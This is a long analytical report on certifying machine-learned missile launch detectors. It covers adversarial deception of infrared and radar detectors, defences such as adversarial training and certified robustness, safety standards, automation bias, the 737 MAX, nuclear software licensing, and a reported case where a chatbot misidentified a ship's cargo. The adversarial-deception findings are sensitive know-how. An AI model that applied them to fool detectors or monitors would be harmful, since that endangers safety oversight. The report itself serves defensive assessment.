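The classical methods mostly produced the image that the deceiver wanted, while the learned methods mostly kept the true one. A deceiver with no limit on power could do serious damage to both. The comparison is imperfect because the developers of three of the learned methods had trained them only on simulated data. The experiment also concerned how a computer forms an image, which is a different task from deciding whether the image shows a missile.

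Experiments on combined sensors are more relevant to dual phenomenology. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that combine camera and radar data for self-driving cars. Using recorded road scenes, they simulated a disturbance to one sensor at a time. Severe blurring of the camera images cut one object detector's accuracy score by 25 percent, but removing 70 percent of the radar points cut it by only 3 percent.

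Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the networks' heavy dependence on the camera, whose data are much denser than the car radar's. Missile warning radars are far more capable than car radars, so the imbalance might be smaller or run the other way. But a network that fuses infrared and radar data could still learn to rely mainly on one of them. Operators would then get a "combined" result based mostly on one sensor, and nobody would notice in ordinary conditions because both sensors would agree.

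Zhou and colleagues did not test deception of both sensors together. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, describes attacks designed for combined sensors as relatively underexplored. So there is little public evidence about simultaneous deception of both sensors, the attack that dual phenomenology most needs to withstand.

### From pedestrians to missile plumes

None of these experiments involved a missile, and there are good reasons not to apply their percentages to missile warning. The infrared cameras were a few metres from a person, while a warning satellite may be 36,000 kilometres from a plume. Pedestrian detectors can use the outline of a body, but a distant plume may cover only a few pixels, so a launch detector depends more on brightness and movement over time.

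Chen and colleagues' switchable device also produced temperature differences of only 2 to 3 °C in thermal images, whereas a rocket's exhaust is more than 1,000 °C hotter than its surroundings. They designed it for long-wave infrared, which suits objects near room temperature, but warning satellites use shorter wavelengths, at which hot exhaust stands out.

Two findings probably apply to missile warning too. A detector that is accurate on ordinary scenes may still be easy to deceive, since the one that found 98.7 percent of undisguised people missed most of the disguised ones. Resistance to deception also varies greatly between networks, so a certifier would need to test the exact detector a warning centre plans to install.

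Research on small, distant infrared targets is closer to missile warning. *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector to cope with the image corruptions that harm it most. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) covers "adversarial networks", in which two networks train against each other. In both papers, "adversarial" describes a training technique, so an assessor who sees the word in a supplier's documents should check whether anyone has tried to deceive the product.

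### What the defences can certify

In adversarial training, developers deliberately disturb training examples in ways that cause mistakes, then train the network to answer correctly anyway. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, tested this on infrared road scenes. They scored detectors from 0 to 100 for finding objects without adding false ones. In three of the attacks, no pixel could change by more than about 3 percent of full brightness:

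| Training of the same detector | Ordinary images | Images under the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6 | 12 to 13 |
| Best adversarial version | 73.9 | 67 to 71 |

This is a large gain for a moderate loss of ordinary accuracy. However, Zhao and colleagues also tested simulated patches on pedestrians. Such patches can change part of an image much more, and they still deceived the improved detector 66 percent of the time.

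A defence may also fail against a new attack method. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports an attack that existing defences could not stop, and a new defence that detected it with a score of up to 99 percent. The researchers designed the new defence for that attack, so the score is little evidence that it would detect others. Adversarial training and similar defences are worth having, but a certifier can credit them only for stopping the attacks tested.

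Certified robustness instead guarantees the network's result for every input within a stated distance of a recording, like the earlier proofs about small pixel changes. In the small network from earlier, a launch with brightness 2 and movement 1 scores 2, above the threshold of 1. Changing both inputs by up to r lowers the score by at most 2r, so the network will always report the launch for any r up to 0.5. The missile it failed to report had a brightness of 6, a change of 4, which is far outside the guarantee.

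For large networks, developers can use randomised smoothing. They add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy and take a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network answers "launch" with probability p, the vote can't change for any disturbance smaller than:

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 10 percent of full brightness and p is 99 percent, r is about 23 percent. The guarantee then covers a change of just under 23 percent in one pixel, or just under 0.23 percent in every pixel of a 100-by-100 image. Developers estimate p from samples, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

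Such a certificate would be useful against sensor noise and slight data tampering. It would not cover a decoy that adds a bright source, because an adversary who stages a scene can change the image by much more than r.

Dual phenomenology can help with large changes, because the deceiver may have to produce false evidence in two kinds of physics at the same place and time. How much it helps depends on the deceiver's aim and on how the warning centre combines the reports:

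| Rule for a warning | To hide an attack, an adversary must deceive | To stage a false one, an adversary must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Both sensors must agree | One sensor | Both sensors |

This is the same trade-off as with the two airport sign networks that had to agree, and sending unconfirmed reports to an operator would again ease it. No one can honestly give a failure rate for the protection against deception, but an assessor can verify that the two judgements are separate and that neither can silently cancel the other.

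### What the safety and security standards cover

Under IEC 61508, engineers must consider foreseeable malevolent or unauthorised actions when they identify hazards, and should carry out a security analysis if they find a credible threat. For guidance, the standard refers them to IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems.

IEC 62443 has four security levels, which resemble SILs but don't set failure rates. They describe the attacker, from someone who causes a breach casually or by accident at level 1 to a highly motivated group with extensive resources at level 4. Risktec's *Cyber-security meets functional safety* describes these levels as much more subjective than SILs because the threat is subjective. This is fair, but a precise failure rate for an adversary would be worse because it would give false confidence.

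Other documents address both safety and security but cover little beyond the computer. BSI's *Safety of machinery security aspects related to functional safety* concerns weaknesses in a machine's control system that an attacker could exploit. The OPC Foundation, an industrial automation group, states that one of its safety specifications does not reduce the risk of malicious attack. Users must arrange that protection separately under IEC 62443, and the specification's compliance tests do not cover security.

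Aviation's main security process standard, DO-326A, covers unauthorised electronic interaction with an aircraft's systems, including malware, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. In the United States, nuclear plant operators must protect their safety-related computers and networks against cyberattacks, including attacks that alter data or software.

All these rules could help protect a warning centre from intruders, but they offer no method for testing how a working sensor responds to a staged scene. The omission makes sense for a chemical plant, because the owner controls the vessel that the sensor measures and can protect it with fences and guards. In missile warning, however, the adversary controls the missile, the launch site and the time of launch.

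One idea from nuclear plant security would transfer well. US plants must withstand attacks up to a "design basis threat", an official description of the adversary's capabilities. A warning authority could write a similar description of the decoys, false signatures and jamming that a detector must handle. An independent team could then test those cases and keep the details secret, as the Air Force does when it searches weapon software for sabotage. This would replace a probability that can't be measured with a requirement that a detector can meet or fail. The test would be only as good as the intelligence behind the description, and the authority would have to update the description as adversaries changed.

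### Older detectors and the limits of physics

An adversary can deceive handwritten detectors too. A rule with a fixed brightness threshold misses anything dimmer, and Dorje and colleagues' experiment suggests that classical signal processing is sometimes easier to deceive than a learned detector. Rejecting a learned detector only because someone could deceive it might leave a warning centre with an older, worse one.

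Physics also limits what a deceiver can fake. A heavy missile must burn tonnes of propellant to leave the atmosphere, which produces a great deal of heat. A convincing fake needs a similar heat source moving along a believable path and an object there for radar to detect. Faking 200 launches this way could require close to 200 rockets. Faking a large attack is therefore much harder than hiding one pedestrian from a camera.

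However, they protect a learned detector only if its score depends on physical features of a launch that are hard to fake. The network might instead have learned to rely on a background feature that happened to accompany launches in the archive, and an adversary might be able to change that feature easily. Reviewers can't find such a weakness by reading the network's weights, so they would have to test for it after each retraining.

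The fairest test would therefore run the old detector and the learned one on the same staged scenes and compare their mistakes. If the learned detector did better, the authority could still keep both in service, so that an adversary hiding a launch would have to deceive both. But both would use the same infrared data, so an assessor would need to measure how often the same scene misleads both before giving safety credit for using the two together.

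## Setting criticality when a human reviews the warning

DALs and SILs both depend on how much harm a failure could do, but a learned detector in the US warning chain would probably only advise human reviewers. The crew at Buckley, NORAD's commander and the president would all have to accept a false report before it could contribute to a nuclear war, so a developer could argue for a lower level. The level matters because a learned component can meet every objective at DAL D, while guidance for levels A and B doesn't yet exist.

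### Grading software by how much it controls

The US military has a written rule for this in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), its general standard for finding and reducing hazards. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability. The standard considers the failure probability of software "difficult at best" to determine, so engineers instead combine severity with how much control the software has. The result is a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5, which sets the analysis that developers must do. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, launch detection software might be graded like this:

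| Control category | Possible example | Index | What developers must analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Fires an interceptor before anyone can step in | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Reports a launch that the crew must act on at once | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant, fault tolerant | Reports a launch that several independent safeguards check | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
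| 4. Influential | Ranks tracks that operators examine anyway | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Studies old launches on a separate computer | 5 | Nothing |

Developers must also run in-depth safety tests for indices 1 to 3.

Software that fires interceptors and software that ranks tracks could both contribute to a catastrophe, but the ranking software is classed as only "influential" and needs no analysis of its design or code. A learned detector would have the most trouble with that analysis because nobody can read its weights, so its developer has a strong reason to call it influential.

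The wording leaves less room than it seems to for lowering a detector's criticality because a human reviews its warnings. Software counts as "influential" only if no operator has to act to avoid an accident, and when a detector falsely reports a mass attack, someone has to reject the report. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazard. Separate radar processing would be one, but a second is harder to find if the operators and commanders are all looking at the same infrared report. A detector whose reports a crew must handle at once fits category 2 best, which gives it the same criticality index as one that acts alone. Missed attacks are harder to classify, because the standard covers unintentional harm and an enemy attack is intentional.

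Developers who can't complete the analysis may still be able to field the software. At index 1, they must record its contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or seeks formal acceptance of the risk, including the risk from weights that no one can interpret. A representative of the users must agree to that acceptance.

The standard also ranks human safeguards among the least effective ways to reduce risk. Its ranking starts with removing the hazard and ends with signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For catastrophic hazards, developers should avoid relying on that last group alone. An instruction telling operators to check the detector's reports is a procedure, so it falls in that group.

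One weakness is that the severity scale gives a nuclear war the same rating as a fatal workshop accident, because a single death or a loss of $10 million already counts as catastrophic. The Department of Defense lets its components approve modified tables, and a warning authority would probably need one.

These categories come from the 2012 text. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current version to September 2023, and *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, a page in the EverySpec standards library, lists revision E as active. According to a 2024 presentation to the NDIA, a defence industry association, reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force would prepare a revision F if officials approved it. Revision F seems not to have come out by late 2026.

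### Credit in cockpits and control rooms

Aircraft collision warning software has a higher assurance level where the crew has less time to question its advice. TCAS II, the system airliners carry, first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots where to look for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, and the pilots should start to respond within about five seconds. Manufacturers typically develop this software to DAL B, even though a pilot always has the controls. Simpler systems that only point out traffic are typically DAL C, the level Daedalean also sought for its detector.

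Human review can also make things worse. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The pilots followed the controller and hit an aircraft that was descending on its own TCAS instruction, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Pilots are now supposed to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions, so a certifier can hardly count on pilots to catch TCAS mistakes.

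Under IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for chemical plants and similar sites, engineers may claim that an operator responding to an alarm from an ordinary control system reduces the risk by a factor of 10 at most. To claim more, they have to build the alarm as a safety function with its own SIL. Industry guides add that the alarm should be clear, the response should be simple, and the operator should have enough time to respond, commonly at least ten minutes.

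If a warning authority credited operators with the full factor of 10, it would be assuming that they catch nine out of ten false reports. The detector could then send them one false report per decade and still keep false warnings to one a century. Testers could demonstrate a rate of one per decade in about 30 years, instead of the 300 needed for one per century. That rate is also slightly above the upper limit for SIL 1, so the detector would not need a SIL.

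### How often people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine's advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight while watching gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right, and they could check it against gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded to the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When it recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

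Students with a few minutes of training are a poor stand-in for a missile warning crew. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested professionals on a task closer to launch detection. They showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. After a short practice set, 12 of the 40 ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
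|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Catching 46 percent of errors reduces them by a factor of about 1.8, and catching 20 percent by about 1.2, both far below 10. With a factor of 1.8, testers of the launch detector would still need over 160 years without a false report. The comparison is rough because the radiologists got almost a fifth of the cases wrong even with correct advice, so the AI did not cause every error. Also, no hospital would keep a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time, though rarer errors might well make people less watchful.

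In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after getting advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only indirect evidence about trained crews, but it suggests that a short course on AI could leave operators more trusting of it than no course would.

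Chatbots seem to have a similar effect. Defense One (2026) reports on a January 2026 Wharton study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who use the term "cognitive surrender" for people spending less and less time checking the results they get from language models. Their three experiments gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people. In the first, correct answers from the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and wrong answers lowered it by about 15.

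A learned filter might help operators miss fewer real launches, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered pictures for objects missed 7 percent of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. With 1,200 false tracks per real launch, operators are searching for something much rarer. A filter that removed 80 percent of the false tracks would make real launches five times as common among the tracks operators see. That gain has to be weighed against any real launches the filter removes.

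### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear case of a hazard rating that depended on people catching a fault. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the nose angle.

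Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would notice the movement, pull back, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the electric trim motor by following a procedure they already knew. They therefore rated the failure "major" in normal flight, which corresponds to DAL C. A "catastrophic" rating would have prevented MCAS from relying on a single sensor, because FAA rules don't allow one failure to cause a catastrophe.

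The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would trigger MCAS. On a real aircraft, the same bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to find one fault among several alarms. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. According to a 2020 investigation by a House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

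Boeing later let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, instead of 0.6, but kept the "major" rating. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Three crews then had the fault on passenger flights. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The next day, another crew flying the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control, and 189 people died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

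The pilots were trained professionals, and the procedure worked for one crew. But Boeing had used the expected human response to lower the rating, which permitted a weaker design. Nobody had tested that response under the conditions the fault would produce. A warning authority could repeat this mistake by testing operators on single false tracks in a quiet room. A false report of 200 missiles would arrive with other alarms, and commanders would be on the telephone asking for an answer.

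### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that military staff had acted on an AI error (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it.

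*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, which apparently made them look like ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation.

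CNN's account relies on four unnamed people who knew of the episode, and some details come from only two of them. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that it isn't known exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials found the mistake.

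If the account is right, people caught the error, but only after others had accepted it and started to act. Those who caught it also had time to go back to the underlying intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from. A chatbot describing cargo is very different from a network scoring infrared tracks, and one incident can't establish an error rate. But the incident is still a good reason to require launch reports to include the sources of their evidence.

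### Where the credit disappears

Human review is most useful when the reviewer has time, has other evidence and knows there is something to check. In missile warning, one of these conditions is often missing.

A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take far less. Detection, radar confirmation, assessment and the president's decision must fit into that time. The first operator may have a minute or so, while plant engineers commonly require at least ten minutes before they claim that an operator reduces risk by a factor of 10.

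The operator also needs evidence besides the detector's output to judge whether that output is right. If the screen shows only "launch, 97 percent" and a position on a map, the operator can reject a launch from the middle of an ocean where no submarine could be, but has no grounds for rejecting a plausible one. An operator who can replay the raw infrared images and see separate radar data can assess whether a launch occurred. Adding reviewers helps little if each sees only the detector's output, because the same plausible error can mislead all of them.

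Human review cannot catch a launch that the detector rejects without alerting operators. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of launches, and operators wrongly dismiss 2 percent of the real ones it reports. Together they miss 2.98 percent, nearly three times as many as the detector alone. Credit for human review should therefore apply only to false alarms, unless operators also see the tracks that the detector rejected.

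### Human control in US law and policy

The US government has repeatedly promised human control over nuclear weapons, but most of these promises concern the decision to launch and what follows. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defence act, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Much like the nuclear surety rules, this principle applies to the steps after the president has decided. The same section lists early warning networks among the things AI could strengthen. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, also interprets it as allowing AI in early warning.

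The Defense Department had gone further in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A launch report informs such a decision. However, this was a policy statement by the Biden administration, and the 2025 act mentions "execution" but not "informing". An operator who approves every report without looking closely would satisfy even the broader wording.

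In November 2024, China joined the United States in stating that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. They also think the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

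Congress was considering stronger rules in 2026. One Senate bill would bar the Defense Department from using AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would ban using AI to decide a launch and require rules on testing and human oversight before the military fields AI in weapons, according to a PolicyRisk summary. Senator Mark Kelly also added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such guardrails in the final act. None of these descriptions mentions missile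 warning, and a detector that only reports launches does not decide on or execute a launch.

### Two ways to set the level

Supporters of a lower level can point out that a false report has to pass several people and usually a radar before it can do any harm. Those people can also consider the political and military situation. Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires understanding that situation, which AI systems may not be able to do. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false alarm in 1983, is the usual example of such human judgment. Also, if an authority demanded level A evidence for every aid, it would probably approve none, and crews would get no help with the false tracks.

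The opposing view is that the detector should be graded by the worst decision it could prompt. Developers would then have to demonstrate the value of human review, rather than assume it when they choose the level. The 737 MAX is strong evidence for this view, and so are the radiologists, who accepted most of the wrong ratings even though no one was pressuring them. A low initial level may also become hard to correct. If the detector works well for years, crews will probably rely on it more, even though it is still certified as advisory.

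The second view is the safer default for any detector that can hide a track or whose report starts the warning process. The first view is reasonable for an extra list that ranks tracks, if crews still examine all of the tracks and see the raw data.

An authority could also measure the credit by testing crews. Airports already test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images they examine. A warning centre could show crews false reports from the detector, mixed with real ones, under realistic time pressure. If they caught 29 false reports in a row, the authority could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of errors like those, which would justify the factor of 10. The tests would have to run on consoles isolated from the live system. Crews would also need to repeat them each time the detector is retrained, because the new version may make mistakes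 that they haven't learned to recognise.

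## How nuclear power regulators have licensed software

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when readings such as pressure pass a limit. It acts without waiting for an operator, so its designers can't argue for a lower grade by saying that a person will review its decisions. When power companies began to use computers for this job in the 1980s, regulators had to judge programs that nobody could test completely. Darlington in Canada and Sizewell B in Britain show how regulators did this.

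### Darlington and the comparison of tables

The Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario has four reactors, each with two shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. In 1982 the power company, Ontario Hydro, decided to implement all the shutdown logic in software, which no Canadian plant had done before. The two systems ran different programs on different computers, and each had three redundant channels.

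Programmers had already written the software when the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, concluded that it couldn't tell whether the software was good enough, because there was no precise statement of requirements to compare it with. The Board hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who proposed a line-by-line inspection, and Ontario Hydro reluctantly agreed. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, Parnas, Asmis and Madey describe the aim as a systematic comparison of a program's behaviour with its engineering specification.

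One team wrote the required behaviour as tables. Another team worked from the code and made tables of what each piece of the program actually did. Other people then compared the two sets and audited the work. For a simple pressure trip, the comparison might look like this:

| Pressure | Required output | Output according to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Trip | Trip |
| Exactly 10 | Trip | Same as last time |
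| Between 9.8 and 10 | Same as last time | Same as last time |
| 9.8 or below | No trip | No trip |

The programmer has typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". A tester trying pressures at random could easily miss this, but someone comparing the columns would find it. Inspectors can also check that the rows cover every possible pressure without overlapping.

The inspection was expensive and delayed the station's licence. The Board accepted the software but considered it too hard to maintain, so Ontario Hydro had to redesign it. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* describes the 1990s redesign, in which engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start and verified the design against the requirements.

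For this they used a four-variable model. In a pressure trip, the variables are the real pressure in the pipe, the number the computer reads, the number it sends out and the position of the shutdown rods. Engineers specify how the rods should respond to the pressure. They also know from the sensor's calibration how it converts pressure to a number, so they can work out what the software must do with every number it could read.

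A launch detector fails at that step because no one has a formula connecting a rising missile to the pixel values the computer reads. The tables would also be far too long to read because they could need a row for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

### Sizewell B and the reliability claim

The Sizewell B reactor in England began generating power in 1995. Its primary protection system has four redundant channels and shuts the reactor down if two of them signal for a shutdown. The software had around 100,000 lines, far more than Darlington's. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

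Nuclear Electric added several independent checks to those of the supplier, Westinghouse. The largest was a static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work. The analysts used MALPAS, a tool that translates code into a mathematical form and works out how each output depends on the inputs along every path. They compared the results with the specification. Another check compared the source code with the contents of the memory chips, in case the compiler had introduced a fault.

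Engineers also tested the system on a very large number of simulated plant faults and compared its responses with those of a separate model. This dynamic testing checked the program and the computer together, which static analysis can't do.

Nuclear Electric had wanted to claim that the system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. After all this work, the inspectorate accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. Nuclear Electric could accept the weaker claim partly because the station also has a secondary protection system, which uses simpler, hard-wired logic instead of computers and covers the more frequent faults.

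The second system can't share a software fault with the first, and designers of later reactors have kept this arrangement. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* describes two computerised platforms and a separate "Non-Computerised Safety System" for the UK EPR reactor.

Licensing history can't confirm that 1 in 1,000 was right, because a station needs its protection system too rarely to test the figure. The more useful lesson is that the inspectorate did not accept a stronger reliability claim just because the software had been checked extensively, and did not let safety depend on the 1 in 1,000 figure alone.

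### The rules that embody these lessons

The international standard IEC 61226 sorts a nuclear plant's functions into three categories, and other standards set the software requirements for each:

| Category | Role | Example | Software standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Main role in preventing unacceptable harm | Emergency shutdown | IEC 60880 |
| B | Supports or complements category A | Controls that keep the plant within its limits | IEC 62138 |
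| C | Indirect or auxiliary role | Some monitoring and alarms | IEC 62138 |

IEC 60880, first issued in 1986, requires simple, predictable programs and verification by people independent of the developers. Even when software meets that standard, IEC 61226 suggests claiming no better than about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for any single system that relies on software. IEC 61226 also sorts functions by their importance to safety, from category A (highest) to category C. By analogy, a learned detector whose report starts the warning process would be in category A, and an extra list that ranks tracks might be in category C.

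In the United States, the basic standard for reactor safety systems is IEEE 603, which requires that no single failure disable a safety function. IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses both, and its software guides cover verification, configuration management, testing, requirements and the development process.

Four identical channels satisfy the single-failure rule, but one software fault could stop all of them. The NRC therefore asks applicants for a separate assessment of diversity and defence in depth. Applicants must assume that the software fails in every channel at once and show, for each accident in the plant's safety analysis, that a different means can still deal with it. Since 2023, applicants have also been able to use risk analysis to argue that a particular common-cause failure needs less protection.

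British regulators ask for two sets of evidence, called production excellence and independent confidence-building. EDF Energy (2024) describes the process for bought-in devices. Assessors first use a questionnaire based on IEC 61508 to examine how the manufacturer developed the product. The plant's operator, or someone acting for it, then gathers other evidence about the intended use, such as code analysis, earlier service records and random tests. The two sets must be independent, so that a manufacturer's mistake doesn't affect both.

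The pairing would suit a learned detector fairly well. Learning assurance records could supply the production evidence, and an outside team with its own secret launch recordings could build the independent confidence. However, assessors could no longer analyze the code to understand the detector's decisions, so they would have to rely more on testing, which regulators are already wary of. Several countries' regulators have agreed a common position on safety-critical software, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes. It starts from the view that an assessment can't be limited to verifying and testing the finished product. ONR's guidance for inspectors adds that the reliability claimed for a system should reflect how novel it is and how much relevant experience exists. Both considerations suggest that only limited reliability could be claimed for a neural network.

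### What regulators say about AI

In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. It advises developers to start from existing nuclear standards, identify where those don't fit, and fill the gaps with other measures. Its main practical advice, much like the solution at Sizewell B, is to use the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. For example, a conventional program could restrict the AI's outputs to a range that is always safe.

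CNSC, ONR and NRC also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. These claims are a little too strong for a frozen launch detector, because a test on 299 independent launches puts an upper bound on its miss rate for similar launches. But they hold for conditions that nobody can sample, such as a mass attack. Where failure would be bad enough, the regulators think it would be "very challenging" to justify using AI at all.

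The NRC also commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to look for gaps in its rules, and the institute found potential gaps in 71 of the more than 500 regulatory guides it examined. Many of these guides assume that a person will do a task, such as a periodic test. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute considered the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI but thought they might need additions. It wanted fail-safe designs that recognise inputs very different from the training data, catch strange outputs and stop errors from spreading. The NRC describes its framework as generally sufficient for AI.

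That conclusion is less encouraging than it sounds, because a rule can permit a learned component without specifying what evidence would be enough for a reviewer. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete. His NRC working group preferred to write new guidance, and ranked new regulations and reliance on industry AI standards among its least favoured options.

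The NRC and two national laboratories prepared a mock application to find out what reviewing an AI application would involve. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the plan, in which Argonne would supply a representative machine learning application and Sandia a way to evaluate it. The exercise covered condition monitoring, which uses software to monitor equipment for signs of trouble. The team presented a draft report in March 2026 (NRC, *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*). In April, an international group under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reported on a similar exercise about real-time plant monitoring (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026).

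In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), regulators and companies discuss two real proposals for using networks trained on labelled images and then frozen. One would inspect X-ray pictures of welds. The software would mark each picture as clear or defective, and a radiographer would review the pictures with serious defects but only a sample of the clear ones. The target is to find 90 percent of serious defects with 95 percent confidence, which is the industry's current standard. Finding every defect in a test of 29 would be enough to show this.

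The weld software resembles a filter that hides false missile tracks, because no person would see most of the defects it missed. The developers trained and tested it only on pictures of defects, so their tests can't measure how often it would reject a sound weld. ONR points out that other layers of protection would limit the harm from a missed defect. A missile warning authority would need to find an equivalent layer before accepting a 90 percent target.

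ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with British regulation, which sets goals instead of prescribing methods. But it had limited information and doesn't treat its findings as a formal position. The same report summarises research for ONR that found no suitable way yet to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences, but found that combining AI with other technology could work in many applications. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), part of that research, recommends assessing the whole system before the AI component. It also describes assuring software that keeps learning in service as infeasible in most cases.

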